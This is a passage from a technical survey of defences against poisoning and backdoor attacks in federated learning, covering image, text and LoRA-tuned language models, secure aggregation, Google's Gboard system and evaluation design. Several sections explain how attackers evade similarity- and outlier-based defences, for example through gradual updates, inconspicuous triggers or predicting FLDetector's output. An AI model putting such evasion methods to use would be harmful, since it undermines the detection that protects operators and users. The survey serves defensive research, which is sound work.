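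Attackers can evade a defence without knowing its exact rule if they can guess that the server looks for outliers. Li and colleagues tested a lone attacker that used a less conspicuous trigger and changed its model more gradually. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum's true positive rate fell from 93.5% against the ordinary attack to 5.5% against this one, and FLAME's fell from 99.0% to 30.5%. Detection also varied between datasets. Against Chameleon, a more advanced attack, FLAME flagged 98.0% of malicious updates on EMNIST, 10.0% on CIFAR-10 and none on CIFAR-100.

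A sophisticated attack can also be easier for FoolsGold to stop. The AlignIns tests include Neurotoxin, in which malicious clients avoid the weights that recently changed most in the global model. On non-IID CIFAR-10, the weaker version of Neurotoxin succeeded 3.77% of the time against FoolsGold and the stronger version 1.49%. A simpler backdoor succeeded 20.24% and 83.27% of the time. Under plain averaging, Neurotoxin succeeded 42.29% and 76.63% of the time. The AlignIns paper attributes FoolsGold's success to the attackers all avoiding the same weights, which makes their updates more alike.

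The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, where FoolsGold greatly reduced Neurotoxin's success but let the simpler backdoor work more than 90% of the time. None of these attackers knew which defence the server used, so the results are weak evidence about attackers who do. They show that an attack designed to avoid one kind of defence can make the attackers easier for another kind to detect.

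Researchers who propose a defence usually also design the informed attacks used to test it. Zhang and colleagues' attempts to evade Dim-Krum worked little better than ordinary attacks, but they tested them with one attacker and IID data, the easiest conditions for Dim-Krum. With four attackers, or with one attacker and non-IID data, ordinary attacks already have a success rate above 50%, and an informed attack could do better.

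AlignIns also did well against informed attackers, who succeeded at most 2.34% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.48% on CIFAR-100. However, both attacks targeted its comparison of signs but not its check on overall direction. Coward's true positive rate fell from 100.0% to 62.5% when the attacker tried to preserve the planted behaviour, but the backdoor then worked only 22.9% of the time because the two goals interfered.

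### Batch size and the length of local training

Clients that train on small batches send noisier updates. This noise can hide the similarity between sybils, but it can also keep honest clients with similar data from looking like sybils. When Fung and colleagues varied the batch size from 1 to 100, attacks by five sybils almost never succeeded, apart from a small effect on the Amazon reviews with one example per batch.

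Noise did more harm when combined with mixed data. When a fifth of the sybils' MNIST data had correct labels and each batch contained one example, attacks got past FoolsGold unless it added up each client's earlier updates. Adding up updates works only if the server can recognise each client across rounds.

The batch-size tests gave honest clients and sybils the same batch size, but the server can't enforce this. Fung and colleagues warn that attackers may ignore the size the operator specifies. Batch size also tends to change with the task. In their main tests, it was 50 for MNIST and KDDCup99, 10 for the Amazon reviews and 8 for the face images.

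In *Defending against Data Poisoning Attacks*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues tested Krum and two other rules based on medians and trimmed averages. They flipped labels in two image datasets and varied the batch size from 16 to 1,024 examples. Batch size affected the defences when each client sent the gradient from a single batch. Its effect was only moderate in federated learning, where each client passed over its data twice before sending an update. This makes sense because a client that trains on many batches averages out much of the noise from any one of them.

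Longer local training should therefore reduce the noise in updates, but there is little direct evidence of how this affects FoolsGold. Fung and colleagues compared clients that sent an update after every training step with clients that took several steps first. In both cases, FoolsGold stopped label-flipping and backdoor attacks by groups of up to nine sybils. In the label-flipping test, each honest client had a class to itself, so the honest updates would have differed however long the clients trained.

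FoolsGold is at risk when clients train for a long time on similar data, because honest updates may then become nearly identical. Zhang and colleagues' text experiments come closest to this case, with 10,000 local training steps per round on IID data. FoolsGold made no difference in them, but they used only one attacker, which would have been enough to defeat it anyway. Repeating the experiments with several sybils and different amounts of local training would separate the two explanations.

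### The failure conditions compared

In the table, evidence is strong if several teams found the same failure, moderate if one team measured a clear effect, and weak if the experiments changed several conditions at once or hardly tested the condition in question.

| Condition | Rules affected | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A single attacker | FoolsGold, FedGraph | Strong for FoolsGold, on images and text; moderate for FedGraph |
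| Attackers with different goals | FoolsGold | Moderate: one image dataset |
| A large share of malicious clients | Krum, Multi-Krum, Dim-Krum, FLAME | Strong for Krum and Multi-Krum; moderate for Dim-Krum and FLAME |
| Honest clients that differ greatly | Krum, Multi-Krum, Dim-Krum, FLAME | Strong for Multi-Krum on images; moderate for FLAME on images and for Krum and Dim-Krum on text |
| Honest clients that are too alike | FoolsGold | Moderate: it failed on health records when sybils added noise, but not in the overlap tests on images |
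| Too many weights compared | FoolsGold, Dim-Krum | Moderate: a clear effect for each, but against one type of attack |
| Too few weights compared | FoolsGold | Weak: one test on MNIST |
| Attackers who know the rule | FoolsGold | Moderate: one model on MNIST, with the number of sybils estimated |
| Attackers who avoid looking like outliers | Multi-Krum, FLAME | Moderate: three image datasets, with large differences between them |
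| A root dataset that is too small | FLTrust | Weak: most clients were also malicious |
| Batch size | Krum, FoolsGold | Moderate for Krum on images; weak for FoolsGold, which had one small failure on text |
| Long local training on similar data | FoolsGold | Weak: predicted, but not tested separately |

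## What deployed systems allow the server to see

In the experiments so far, the server could read every client's update. Operators of deployed systems often try to prevent this, because an update can reveal something about the data used to compute it. A defence that compares updates may then be unable to access the individual updates it needs.

### What secure aggregation hides

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that gives the server the sum of the clients' updates but not the individual updates. In a simple version, each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose three clients want to change a weight by 3, 5 and −2. The first and second clients share the number 40, the first and third share 17, and the second and third share 25. The first client sends 3 + 40 + 17 = 60, the second sends 5 − 40 + 25 =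 −10, and the third sends −2 − 17 − 25 = −44. The server can't work out any client's update from these numbers, but it can add them to get 6, which is the correct total.

The sum of the updates doesn't determine how similar they are. In Case A, the worked example with two sybils and three varied honest clients, the five updates add up to (−0.9, 2.1, 1). Five identical updates of (−0.18, 0.42, 0.2) have the same sum, but every pair has a cosine similarity of 1. Fung and colleagues therefore assume that FoolsGold runs without secure aggregation and that the server sees each client's update in every round.

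Krum, FLAME and FedGraph need the individual updates too. FLTrust compares each client's update only with the server's own, but it still needs a separate score for each client, and the sum gives only a combined score. The server could divide the clients into small groups, aggregate each group securely and compare the sums, but each sum would mix any malicious update with honest ones, as in bucketing.

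Even a limit on the length of updates is harder to enforce. In the version that *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes, each phone shortens its update to fit the limit before encrypting it. An attacker who only poisons the phone's data can't avoid this step, but one who has replaced the phone's software can skip it, and the server can't check because it can't measure individual updates.

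### Comparing encrypted updates

Some researchers have tried to compare updates while keeping them secret. *Dual Defense* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) criticises earlier solutions for relying on two servers that don't share information with each other, or on calculations among three parties. Its method, DDFed, needs only one server and uses fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them.

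Each client scales its model to length 1 and encrypts it. The server calculates the cosine similarity between the model's last layer and the last layer of the previous global model, which is also encrypted. It can't read the scores, so it sends them to the clients, who hold the key. The clients decrypt the scores and vote on which clients are honest. The server then combines the accepted models, still encrypted, and the clients decrypt the new global model. The server adds random noise before calculating the scores to stop clients from learning too much about each other from them.

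Xu, Gao and colleagues tested DDFed on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST against three attacks that manipulate updates directly. DDFed added about 2 seconds to a training round that normally takes 10. This delay is short, but both datasets contain small greyscale images in ten classes, so the tests don't show how much DDFed would slow the training of a language model or how well it would detect attackers there.

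Comparing models instead of updates may also leave only a small gap between honest and malicious clients. In the earlier FLAME example, the honest model has a cosine similarity of 0.999 to the previous global model and the malicious one has 0.998, although their updates point in nearly opposite directions. The noise that protects the clients' privacy could easily hide a difference that small.

The shared key is a bigger obstacle when the clients are phones. If every client can decrypt the scores and the global model with the same key, a server that controls one client can use its key to decrypt every client's model. A group of hospitals might accept this risk, but the operator of a system with millions of phones could add a phone of its own to get the key.

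Other encrypted defences have similarly narrow tests. According to *PenTiDef* (2026), ShieldFL, which uses cosine similarity under homomorphic encryption, was tested on MNIST, KDDCup and Amazon. These appear to be the datasets on which FoolsGold protected one-layer classifiers. *SRFed* (2026) is designed for non-IID data and uses encryption that can reveal the inner product of a private vector and a public one. This suits comparing a client's update with a public reference, but FoolsGold has to compare two clients' updates, which are both private.

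### How Google trains its phone keyboard

Gboard, Google's keyboard for Android phones, is one of the best-documented deployments. Its language models suggest the next word and correct typing errors. The models that Xu, Zhang and colleagues describe have between 2.4 and 6.4 million weights, far fewer than the chat models in the LoRA experiments. Google trains a separate model for each combination of language and location, and an estimated 0.8 to 16.6 million phones are available to train each one.

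By 2023, Google had trained more than twenty of these models with differential privacy, which limits how much any one user's data can affect the result. Only two of them also used secure aggregation. For the others, no cryptography prevented the server from comparing updates.

To provide differential privacy, the system shortens any update longer than a limit *C*, then adds random noise to the sum of the updates, with a standard deviation of *zC* for each weight. In one test on British English, *C* was 5, *z* was 7 and 6,500 phones took part in each round. One phone could therefore move the average update by a distance of at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008. The noise in each weight of the average had a standard deviation of about 0.005.

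This also limits poisoning, even when malicious updates look like honest ones. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) lists applicability to a wide range of tasks among the strengths of differential privacy as a defence, but also notes drawbacks, including that a hundred sybils can have a hundred times the influence of a single client. Xu, Zhang and colleagues found that the best value of *C* can vary widely between tasks and models, so the defence also needs some retuning.

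Google has since changed its system so that phones upload encrypted training data instead of updates, as *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes. The data goes to trusted execution environments, protected parts of a server's hardware that hide data from the server's operator. Before uploading, a phone checks that the programs allowed to use its data appear in a public log. The system releases the decryption keys only to those programs, and the operator sees only results with differential privacy. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted hardware has known security limitations.

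The table compares the two systems. The phone counts are for a Japanese model, and the participation figures are for an English model after 5,000 rounds.

| | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| What a phone sends | An update | Encrypted training data |
| What the operator can see | Only the sum, if secure aggregation is on | Only results with differential privacy |
| Phones per round | 6,500 | 6,500 |
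| Phones that contributed | 8.5 million in 38 days | 17.8 million uploads in about 6 days |
| Most rounds any phone joined | 8 | 3 |
| Fewest rounds between two contributions | 561 | 1,822 |

The new design should make some attacks harder. The server's program calculates the updates itself, so an attacker who controls a phone can choose its data but can't send an arbitrary update. The program could also compare the updates inside the trusted hardware, where the operator can't see them. Daly and colleagues don't report making such comparisons.

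Adding a similarity-based defence there would complicate the privacy guarantee. The amount of noise needed depends on how much one client can change the sum, which under plain averaging is at most the length of one shortened update. In the Case B example, where four honest clients nearly agreed, adding one attacker made FoolsGold reduce all four honest clients' weights to zero. If one client can change the weight of every other client, the system needs more noise to hide that client's presence.

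According to Daly and colleagues, Meta's Papaya system combines updates inside trusted hardware but lets phones send them at different times. Two updates may then start from different versions of the model, so they may differ for reasons unrelated to the clients' data. Apple has used federated learning for speech recognition in Siri and for its QuickType keyboard, and groups of hospitals and banks have trained models together.

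### Few updates from each phone

FoolsGold can add up a client's past updates to estimate their overall direction despite the noise in individual rounds. On Gboard's earlier system, even the most active phone would have contributed only eight updates in 5,000 rounds, each from a different stage of training. On the new system, it would have contributed three. Phones contribute rarely by design, because fewer and more widely spaced contributions from each phone give stronger privacy.

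Keeping the history would also take a lot of storage. A full update for a model with 6.4 million weights takes about 26 megabytes at four bytes per weight, so a running total for each of 10 million phones would take about 256 terabytes. FoolsGold could save space by storing only the final layer, but the server would still have to recognise each phone whenever it returned. The server would also have about 21 million pairs of clients to compare in a round of 6,500, up from 45 in a round of ten.

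CONTRA has a further problem because it uses each client's reputation to decide who takes part next. A phone can train only when it is charging and on an unmetered network, among other conditions, so Xu, Zhang and colleagues say the server has limited control over which phones it gets. A reputation that changes by 0.1 per contribution would also change only three times during training on the new system.

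Hospitals and banks are much better suited to a defence that keeps a history of each client's updates. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes "cross-device" systems, with thousands to billions of clients, from "cross-silo" systems, in which 2 to 100 organisations all take part in every round. Twenty hospitals that train for 100 rounds would provide 100 updates each, and the server would need only 190 comparisons per round to cover every pair. But hospitals that have signed a contract know who the other members are, so an attacker would struggle to join under several names. FoolsGold's history is therefore easiest to collect where sybils are least likely. The hospitals would also have to let the server see their updates.

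### How many clients are malicious

Most experiments described so far assumed that at least 10% of clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google Research, argue that this is unrealistic for a large phone system. Gboard has about a billion installations, so controlling a quarter of them would mean controlling 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, or rent or build an undetected network of infected ones. They argue that anyone with that much access could make money more easily through bank fraud or ransomware.

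They suggest an upper limit of about 0.1% for attackers who poison only the data on a phone, and 0.01% for those who break into the phone and change its updates. They then simulated attacks meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. The table gives their accuracy figures under plain averaging for handwritten characters (FEMNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and shopping records (Purchase).

| | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
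|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

The paper concludes that even plain averaging is "highly robust" at realistic shares. This is fair for data poisoning, but a loss of nine or ten percentage points from model poisoning is not small. The paper is also inconsistent, because its results section puts the loss on FEMNIST at about 2 points for model poisoning and 5 for data poisoning. With the default 1,000 clients for CIFAR-10, a share of 0.01% is a tenth of a client, so it is unclear what that simulation represents.

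Shejwalkar and colleagues have stronger evidence for simple defences. Norm bounding shortens any update above a fixed length and then averages as usual. With realistic shares of malicious clients, it kept the loss of accuracy to 1 point or less on all three datasets, about as well as Multi-Krum and with much less computation. They therefore question whether large systems need more complicated rules. They didn't test FoolsGold, but they cite earlier work to say that it causes large losses of accuracy. In the AlignIns experiments, FoolsGold caused almost no loss on non-IID images without attackers.

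Part of their explanation for this robustness is that many rounds contain no attacker when the server picks few clients, which may not apply to Gboard. In their FEMNIST simulation, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients, so if 0.01% of clients were malicious, only about one round in 200 would include an attacker. With 6,500 phones per round, almost one round in two would. Each attacker would have a much smaller share of the average, which helps if something limits the length of its update. The researchers found that without such a limit, picking more clients makes model poisoning worse.

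At these shares, most rounds that include an attacker would include only one, the case FoolsGold can't handle. If the server picks 6,500 phones at random and 0.01% of all phones are malicious, 52% of rounds have no attacker, 34% have exactly one and 14% have two or more.

The study is also limited to attacks that reduce accuracy in general, so a backdoor might succeed at the same shares. It includes no language model, even though its main example is Gboard. The researchers chose images and shopping records because real federated datasets are private.

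Later work partly supports the argument. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) found that data poisoning by up to 5% of clients had a negligible effect on accuracy. Even when 40% of clients were malicious, the effect was minor if each poisoned only a quarter of its data.

The main objection is that not every system is as well protected as Gboard. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) distinguish attackers who take over real clients from those who create fake ones. They accept that the first kind will control less than 1% of clients in a system like Gboard or Siri. But on a less secure platform, an attacker can use free software to run many fake phones on one computer, and these could make up more than 10% of clients. Houmansadr is an author of both papers, so this refines the earlier argument more than it contradicts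 it. An attacker could also use data from a few real devices to make the fake clients more convincing.

Simple defences aren't an adequate substitute at such shares of malicious clients. *XFED* (2026) simulated 10,000 clients, with 1% taking part in each round. Its attack on shopping records reduced accuracy under the SignGuard defence by about 22 points when 5% of clients were malicious and 73 points when 20% were. Researchers also still use high shares as a standard. *BackFed* (2025), a set of tests for comparing backdoor attacks, assumes that an attacker controls 10% of all clients. That share could be realistic for a poorly protected app, but on Gboard it would mean controlling 100 million phones.

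None of the studies or operators' papers discussed here documents a poisoning attack on a deployed federated system, but this is only weak evidence that such attacks haven't happened. As Shejwalkar and colleagues note, an operator whose model loses a few points of accuracy may never learn that the model could have been more accurate. An operator that uses secure aggregation also has no individual updates to examine afterwards.

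### False alarms when attackers are rare

A defence that looks accurate in a test with many attackers can produce mostly false alarms when attackers are rare. In its main test on LLaMA, FedGraph, which groups clients by how many others they resemble, flagged 95.5% of malicious updates and 2.33% of honest ones. At these rates, in a system with 10,000 clients, 10 of them malicious, it would flag about 10 malicious clients and 233 honest ones. Only about 4% of the flagged clients would be malicious.

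| Malicious clients out of 10,000 | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged | Malicious share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3,820 | 140 | 96% |
| 100 | 96 | 231 | 29% |
| 10 | 10 | 233 | 4% |
| 1 | 1 | 233 | 0.4% |

The calculation is probably too generous to FedGraph, since both of its rates were much worse when only one of ten clients was malicious.

The false positive rate would have to be below 0.1% for half of the flagged clients to be malicious when there are 10 attackers. Small experiments can't establish a rate that low. FedGraph's main test used six honest clients, 20 rounds and five triggers, which gives at most about 600 honest updates. Even if the defence had flagged none of them, a true rate of 0.5% would still be plausible.

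The harm from false alarms depends on what the server does with them and which clients they affect. Ignoring 233 random updates out of 10,000 would hardly change the model. Banning the clients would be much worse, because each client risks a false alarm every time it takes part. At a rate of 2.33% per update, an honest phone that joins eight rounds has a 17% chance of at least one false alarm, if the alarms are independent.

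These defences may also repeatedly flag clients with unusual data, such as people who mix two languages or use a regional dialect. Image experiments provide indirect evidence for this. On non-IID CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, Shejwalkar and colleagues report 46.9% accuracy for Krum and 86.6% for plain averaging. But Multi-Krum, which keeps more updates, reached 86.2%, and the results don't show which clients were affected most.

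Direct evidence for languages is missing. Google has separate models for each language and location, so a Welsh speaker's update, for example, wouldn't have to resemble an English speaker's to avoid suspicion. The defence could still flag people whose writing is unusual within their own group. Overall accuracy might barely change as a result, so an operator could check for this by measuring the model's accuracy on rare dialects or topics with and without the defence.

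## Evidence needed to move a defence to a new domain

An operator choosing a defence for a new kind of model could start with independent benchmarks, in which one team runs many defences under the same conditions. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 defences against 15 attacks, in 2,040 combinations of attack, defence, dataset and training conditions. Every combination used MNIST or CIFAR-10, so the benchmark doesn't cover text or tasks that combine text with images. It does show whether the ranking of defences stays the same from one image dataset to another, which should be among the easiest moves.

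### What benchmarks and their critics found

The benchmark used a small network, LeNet-5, for MNIST and a larger one, ResNet-18, for CIFAR-10. Clients had either IID data or a Dirichlet split with an α of 0.5, and sent an update after either one training step or several. The table gives accuracy averaged over these conditions and over the attacks that manipulate updates directly. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 95.1% on MNIST and 71.2% on CIFAR-10 across all the defences.

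| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% |
| FoolsGold | 70.3% | No result |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% |

FLTrust ranked first on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, but its server had data from the same distribution as the clients' data, which an operator in a new domain may not have. The other rules ranked differently on the two datasets. Multi-Krum did worse than plain averaging on MNIST but better on CIFAR-10. Auror, which groups clients by the most informative parts of their updates, did better than plain averaging on MNIST but slightly worse on CIFAR-10. Across the 17 rules with results on both datasets, including plain averaging, the rank correlation is about 0.6, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The two datasets were tested with different networks, so either the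 network or the images could explain the change in order.

FoolsGold has no result on CIFAR-10 because it produced errors when it ran. Zhang, Liu and colleagues blame settings that don't adapt to the dataset, but the fault may lie in this implementation, since FoolsGold's designers ran it on images, network traffic and text without changing its settings.

The ranking of defences also depends on the attack. On MNIST, Krum did worse than plain averaging when attackers manipulated their updates, but it was among the best defences against data poisoning, cutting the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 29.1%.

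The papers that introduce defences rely on similarly narrow tests. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues reviewed 50 of them in *On the Pitfalls of Security Evaluation of Robust Federated Learning* (2023). About 30% relied on MNIST alone, close to half used IID data, and almost 40% tested only simple attacks such as random noise or flipped labels. In *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025), Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues report that only 24% of the papers simulated systems with very many devices and only 4% measured how well the model worked for individual clients. They call the reliance on image classification "exclusive", which is a slight exaggeration because the 2023 review also mentions shopping records and two text datasets, but text was clearly rare.

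Khan and colleagues argue that MNIST is so easy to learn that attacks on it fail regardless of the defence. They tested trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values for each weight and averages the rest. With 20% of clients malicious, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 96.7% on MNIST, from 82% to 65% on FEMNIST and from 82% to 50% on CIFAR-10. These results are a good reason not to rely on MNIST, but showing that the dataset itself was responsible would require testing plain averaging under the same attack. In the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, plain averaging lost about 33 percentage points on MNIST and 14 on CIFAR-10, so MNIST isn't always less vulnerable. Researchers should measure how much damage an attack does without a defence on each dataset they use.

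The most striking failure in the 2025 paper occurred when FLDetector was tested on different sets of small greyscale images. This defence predicts each client's next update from its earlier ones and flags clients whose actual updates are far from the prediction. Khan and colleagues found that it made no mistakes on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST but missed every attacker on FEMNIST. They used the same type of convolutional network for all three datasets, but FEMNIST has 62 classes instead of ten, its test had 300 clients instead of 100, and each client had one person's handwriting. They attribute the failure to the greater differences between FEMNIST's clients, which is plausible, but the test can't separate this from the effects of having more classes and more clients.

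They also recommend testing defences on text. Their one text experiment, on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, used plain averaging and no defence. The attack did no damage when fewer than 2% of clients were malicious. This is useful to know about large systems, but it doesn't show whether any defence can recognise a malicious text update.

### Five steps of evidence

There is little direct evidence outside image classification, so an operator has to judge how far a few experiments in the new domain can support a decision. The table lists five kinds of evidence, from easiest to hardest to obtain.

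| Evidence in the new domain | What it justifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Honest and malicious updates differ in similarity | Testing the defence | Whether a fixed rule can tell them apart |
| The old settings still separate them | Using the defence to detect the tested attack | Whether the trained model is safe and useful |
| The attack fails and the model still does its main task | Using the defence against ordinary versions of that attack | Whether attackers can adapt |
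| Attackers who know the rule fail too | Using it against attackers with the tested knowledge and numbers | Whether the result depends on one team's code or data |
| Other teams get the same results | Recommending the defence for that domain | Other domains, and systems where attackers are much rarer |

Malicious and honest clients can differ in average similarity and still be hard to tell apart. Suppose malicious clients' similarity scores average 0.6 and honest clients' average 0.4, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 0.2. A cut-off halfway between the averages would flag 69% of malicious clients and 31% of honest ones. Researchers should therefore publish the whole distribution of scores, not only the averages, separately for early and late rounds.

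This measurement takes little effort and can rule out a defence early. For example, Zhang and colleagues' measurements were enough to predict that Krum would perform poorly against a text backdoor.

The old threshold can fail on a new task even if the gap between honest and malicious scores is wide. Suppose honest clients score about 0.2 on images and malicious ones about 0.6, and the defence flags anyone above 0.4. If honest clients score 0.5 and malicious ones 0.9 on the new task, the gap is just as wide, but the defence flags everyone. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would fix this, but researchers who choose it by looking at which clients were malicious are using information that an operator doesn't have.

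A fair test can allow researchers to retune a defence, just as engineers adjust learning rates for every new task, as long as the retuning uses only what an operator would know. For example, a defence could set its threshold from the first ten rounds of unlabelled updates, provided that the researchers fix this procedure in advance and test what happens when attackers take part in those rounds.

Good detection is useful only if the resulting model is both safe and usable. When Chen and colleagues applied a standard form of differential privacy to LLaMA, all five backdoors failed completely, but the added noise was so strong that the model produced nonsense. In the benchmark by Zhang, Liu and colleagues, FoolsGold lowered the average success rate of data poisoning on MNIST from 76.7% to 47.9%, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 89.6% to 49.9%.

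Since overall accuracy can hide harm to clients with unusual data, Khan and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy for each client and each class.

A defence can also protect the model without detecting attackers well, as FLAME may do through its added noise. An operator could reasonably use such a defence when training a model, but shouldn't ban clients based on its flags.

Attackers who know how the defence works are a much harder test. Khan and colleagues designed an attack in which each malicious client calculates FLDetector's prediction of its next update and sends that prediction plus a small change. The change is as large as the average distance between predicted and actual updates, so the malicious client looks no less predictable than others. FLDetector missed attackers in all but one of the combinations of dataset, training method and share of malicious clients. Researchers running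 such tests should also report how much harm the attack does, because a client that stays close enough to the prediction may not be able to do much harm.

An informed attack designed for one domain may be too weak to test a defence in another. Attackers who poison an image classifier can make their updates less similar by adding noise or using different images. With a text generator, they can also write different responses that teach the same behaviour. A defence that has survived informed attacks on images therefore needs to be tested on text against a new attack, preferably one created by people who didn't design the defence.

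Replication shows whether a result depends on the original team's choices. For example, a 2023 paper by Khan and colleagues tested FedRecover, which repairs a poisoned model by estimating the updates that clients would have sent. Their results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST were consistent with the original ones, although on Fashion-MNIST they needed a learning rate ten times the published one. On harder datasets, with attackers active during the repair, FedRecover reached 75% accuracy on FEMNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, while retraining from scratch gave 82% and 66%. Repeating the original experiment first was sensible, because otherwise one couldn't tell a coding mistake from a defence that doesn't generalise.

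### One study across four domains

A single study could directly test whether a defence works across tasks by running it on an image classifier, a text classifier, a language model that clients fine-tune with LoRA, and a vision-language model. Keeping everything else the same is difficult, but a collection of captioned photographs would help because each client could hold the same items in all four domains.

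Suppose every item belongs to one of four categories, such as animals, vehicles, food and buildings. The image classifier predicts the category from the photograph, and the text classifier predicts it from the caption. The language model writes the category's name from the caption, and the vision-language model writes it from both the photograph and the caption. If client 7 has mostly vehicles in one domain, it has the same vehicles in the others. Keeping each client's items the same across domains matches the division of data far more closely than using the same α for unrelated datasets.

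Twenty clients could take part in every round, four of them malicious, so that there is always a group of sybils for FoolsGold to detect. The researchers should then repeat the study with one malicious client and again with eight, because some similarity-based defences fail with few attackers and others with many.

Every attacker would try to make the model answer "food" whenever a trigger appears. The trigger has to be a visible pattern in an image and a phrase in a caption. The vision-language model should be tested separately with each type.

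The attacks also need to be equally strong in every domain. Before running any defence, the researchers could adjust the share of poisoned examples in each domain until the backdoor succeeds about 70% of the time under plain averaging. Attacks on language models might not reach a higher target, since Chen and colleagues often saw lower rates there. But one domain may need 10% poisoned data and another 40%, which could change how similar the malicious updates are. The researchers cannot match both the amount of poison and its effect, so they should include a second version of the study with equal amounts.

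The researchers would choose the defence's settings on the image classifier, publish them and use them unchanged elsewhere. They could still choose each model's learning rate separately, provided they do so under plain averaging without attackers. Repeating the study in the other direction, with settings chosen on the language model and applied to images, would also be useful. Success in one direction doesn't guarantee success in the other, because a threshold that is too strict for one domain might be harmless in another.

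The comparison should include these rules at full strength:

| Rule | Why the study needs it |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging | It shows how much damage the attack does without a defence |
| FoolsGold, with its history and importance weighting | It penalises updates that are too close together |
| Multi-Krum, with the correct number of attackers | It penalises updates that are too far apart |
| FLTrust, with a root dataset that covers all four categories | It uses a trusted reference |
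| A limit on the length of updates | It doesn't compare updates at all |
| Removing four clients at random | It shows what a defence achieves by luck |
| Removing exactly the malicious clients | It shows the best result that detection could achieve |

Researchers need to compare a new defence with both FoolsGold and Multi-Krum, because the two make opposite assumptions about whether malicious or honest updates are more alike. If FoolsGold succeeds and Multi-Krum fails, the malicious updates are probably more alike, and a new defence that also succeeds may be no improvement on FoolsGold, which dates from 2018. Chen and colleagues left FoolsGold out of their tests of FedGraph, so those tests can't rule this out. Researchers should also tune each rule the same amount on the image classifier, since they tend to know the best settings for their own method and take their rivals' settings from a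 paper.

Captions are short and simple, and writing a category's name is close to choosing a class. The study would therefore need another test with open-ended responses, such as conversations or medical advice, before anyone applied its results to a chat model. That test can't match the image classifier as closely, because a conversation has no equivalent photograph.

### Separating data type, architecture and data division

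If a defence works on the image classifier but fails on the vision-language model, researchers can find the cause by changing the first setup into the second in small steps.

| Model | What changes from the row above |
|---|---|
| A convolutional network classifies photographs | Starting point |
| A transformer classifies photographs | Architecture |
| The same transformer classifies captions | Data type |
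| The transformer starts from pretrained weights | Starting weights |
| Clients train only LoRA matrices | Trained weights |
| The model writes the category's name | Output |
| The model also receives the photograph | Data type |

The transformer makes the comparison possible because it can process photographs as sequences of patches and captions as sequences of words, with only its input layer changed. If the defence's true positive rate falls when captions replace photographs, the type of data is the likely cause. If the rate falls when the transformer replaces the convolutional network, it would be wrong to conclude that the defence fails on language, because the model is still classifying photographs.

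Some changes can't be made in complete isolation. For example, a vision-language model needs an extra component to read images, which alters the architecture. Researchers can reduce this problem by freezing that component, so that clients still train the same LoRA matrices and the server still compares vectors of the same length.

To test the effect of how data is divided, the researchers would run every row with both a random split and an uneven one. They need to keep both the method of splitting and its severity fixed. Khan and colleagues compared a Dirichlet split with one that puts clients into groups and gives every client in a group the same mix of classes. They used Fashion-MNIST, trimmed mean and the same attack for both. As the data became more uneven, accuracy fell from 80% to 59% with the Dirichlet split but only from 84% to 75% with the grouped one.

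Dividing the data identically in both domains doesn't guarantee equally varied updates. For example, captions about vehicles may make clients' updates more alike than photographs of the same vehicles do. A second version of the experiment could adjust the split until honest updates have the same average cosine similarity in both domains. If the defence fails with matched items but works with matched similarity, the data type matters because it changes how alike honest clients' updates are. An operator could then estimate the risk on a new task by measuring the similarity of honest updates. If the defence fails in both versions, something else about the data is responsible, such as how many weights the backdoor affects.

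Tests that change one condition at a time can miss problems that arise only in combination. For instance, a defence might handle captions and an uneven split of data across clients separately, but fail when a task has both. Testing all eight combinations of two data types, two architectures and two data splits would be enough to find such a problem without testing every possible model.

### How many runs the study needs

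Even a well-designed comparison can mislead if it includes too few runs. In Chen and colleagues' main test with the trigger word "BadMagic", FedGraph's true positive rate was 95%, probably 76 correct decisions out of 80, based on four malicious clients over 20 rounds. The paper gives the number of rounds as both 10 and 20, but 20 fits the reported rates better. FLAME's true positive rates include 31.25% and 13.75%, which are 25 and 11 out of 80 but wouldn't be whole numbers out of 40.

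If those decisions were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 88% to 98%. A rate of 90% in a second domain falls within that range, so it would not be clear evidence of a decline.

The decisions aren't independent, though. A malicious client uses the same poisoned data in every round, so a defence that catches it in one round will probably catch it in the next. The four clients also affect each other's results, because FedGraph judges each client by its links to the others. If any two of *n* decisions have a correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as this number of independent ones:

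$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 80 decisions carry about as much information as 9 independent ones. The confidence interval around a measured rate of 95% would then run from about 64% to nearly 100%. The true correlation can't be determined from one run, so researchers should treat a whole training run as a single observation. Each new run needs a new random seed, a new division of the data and a new choice of malicious clients.

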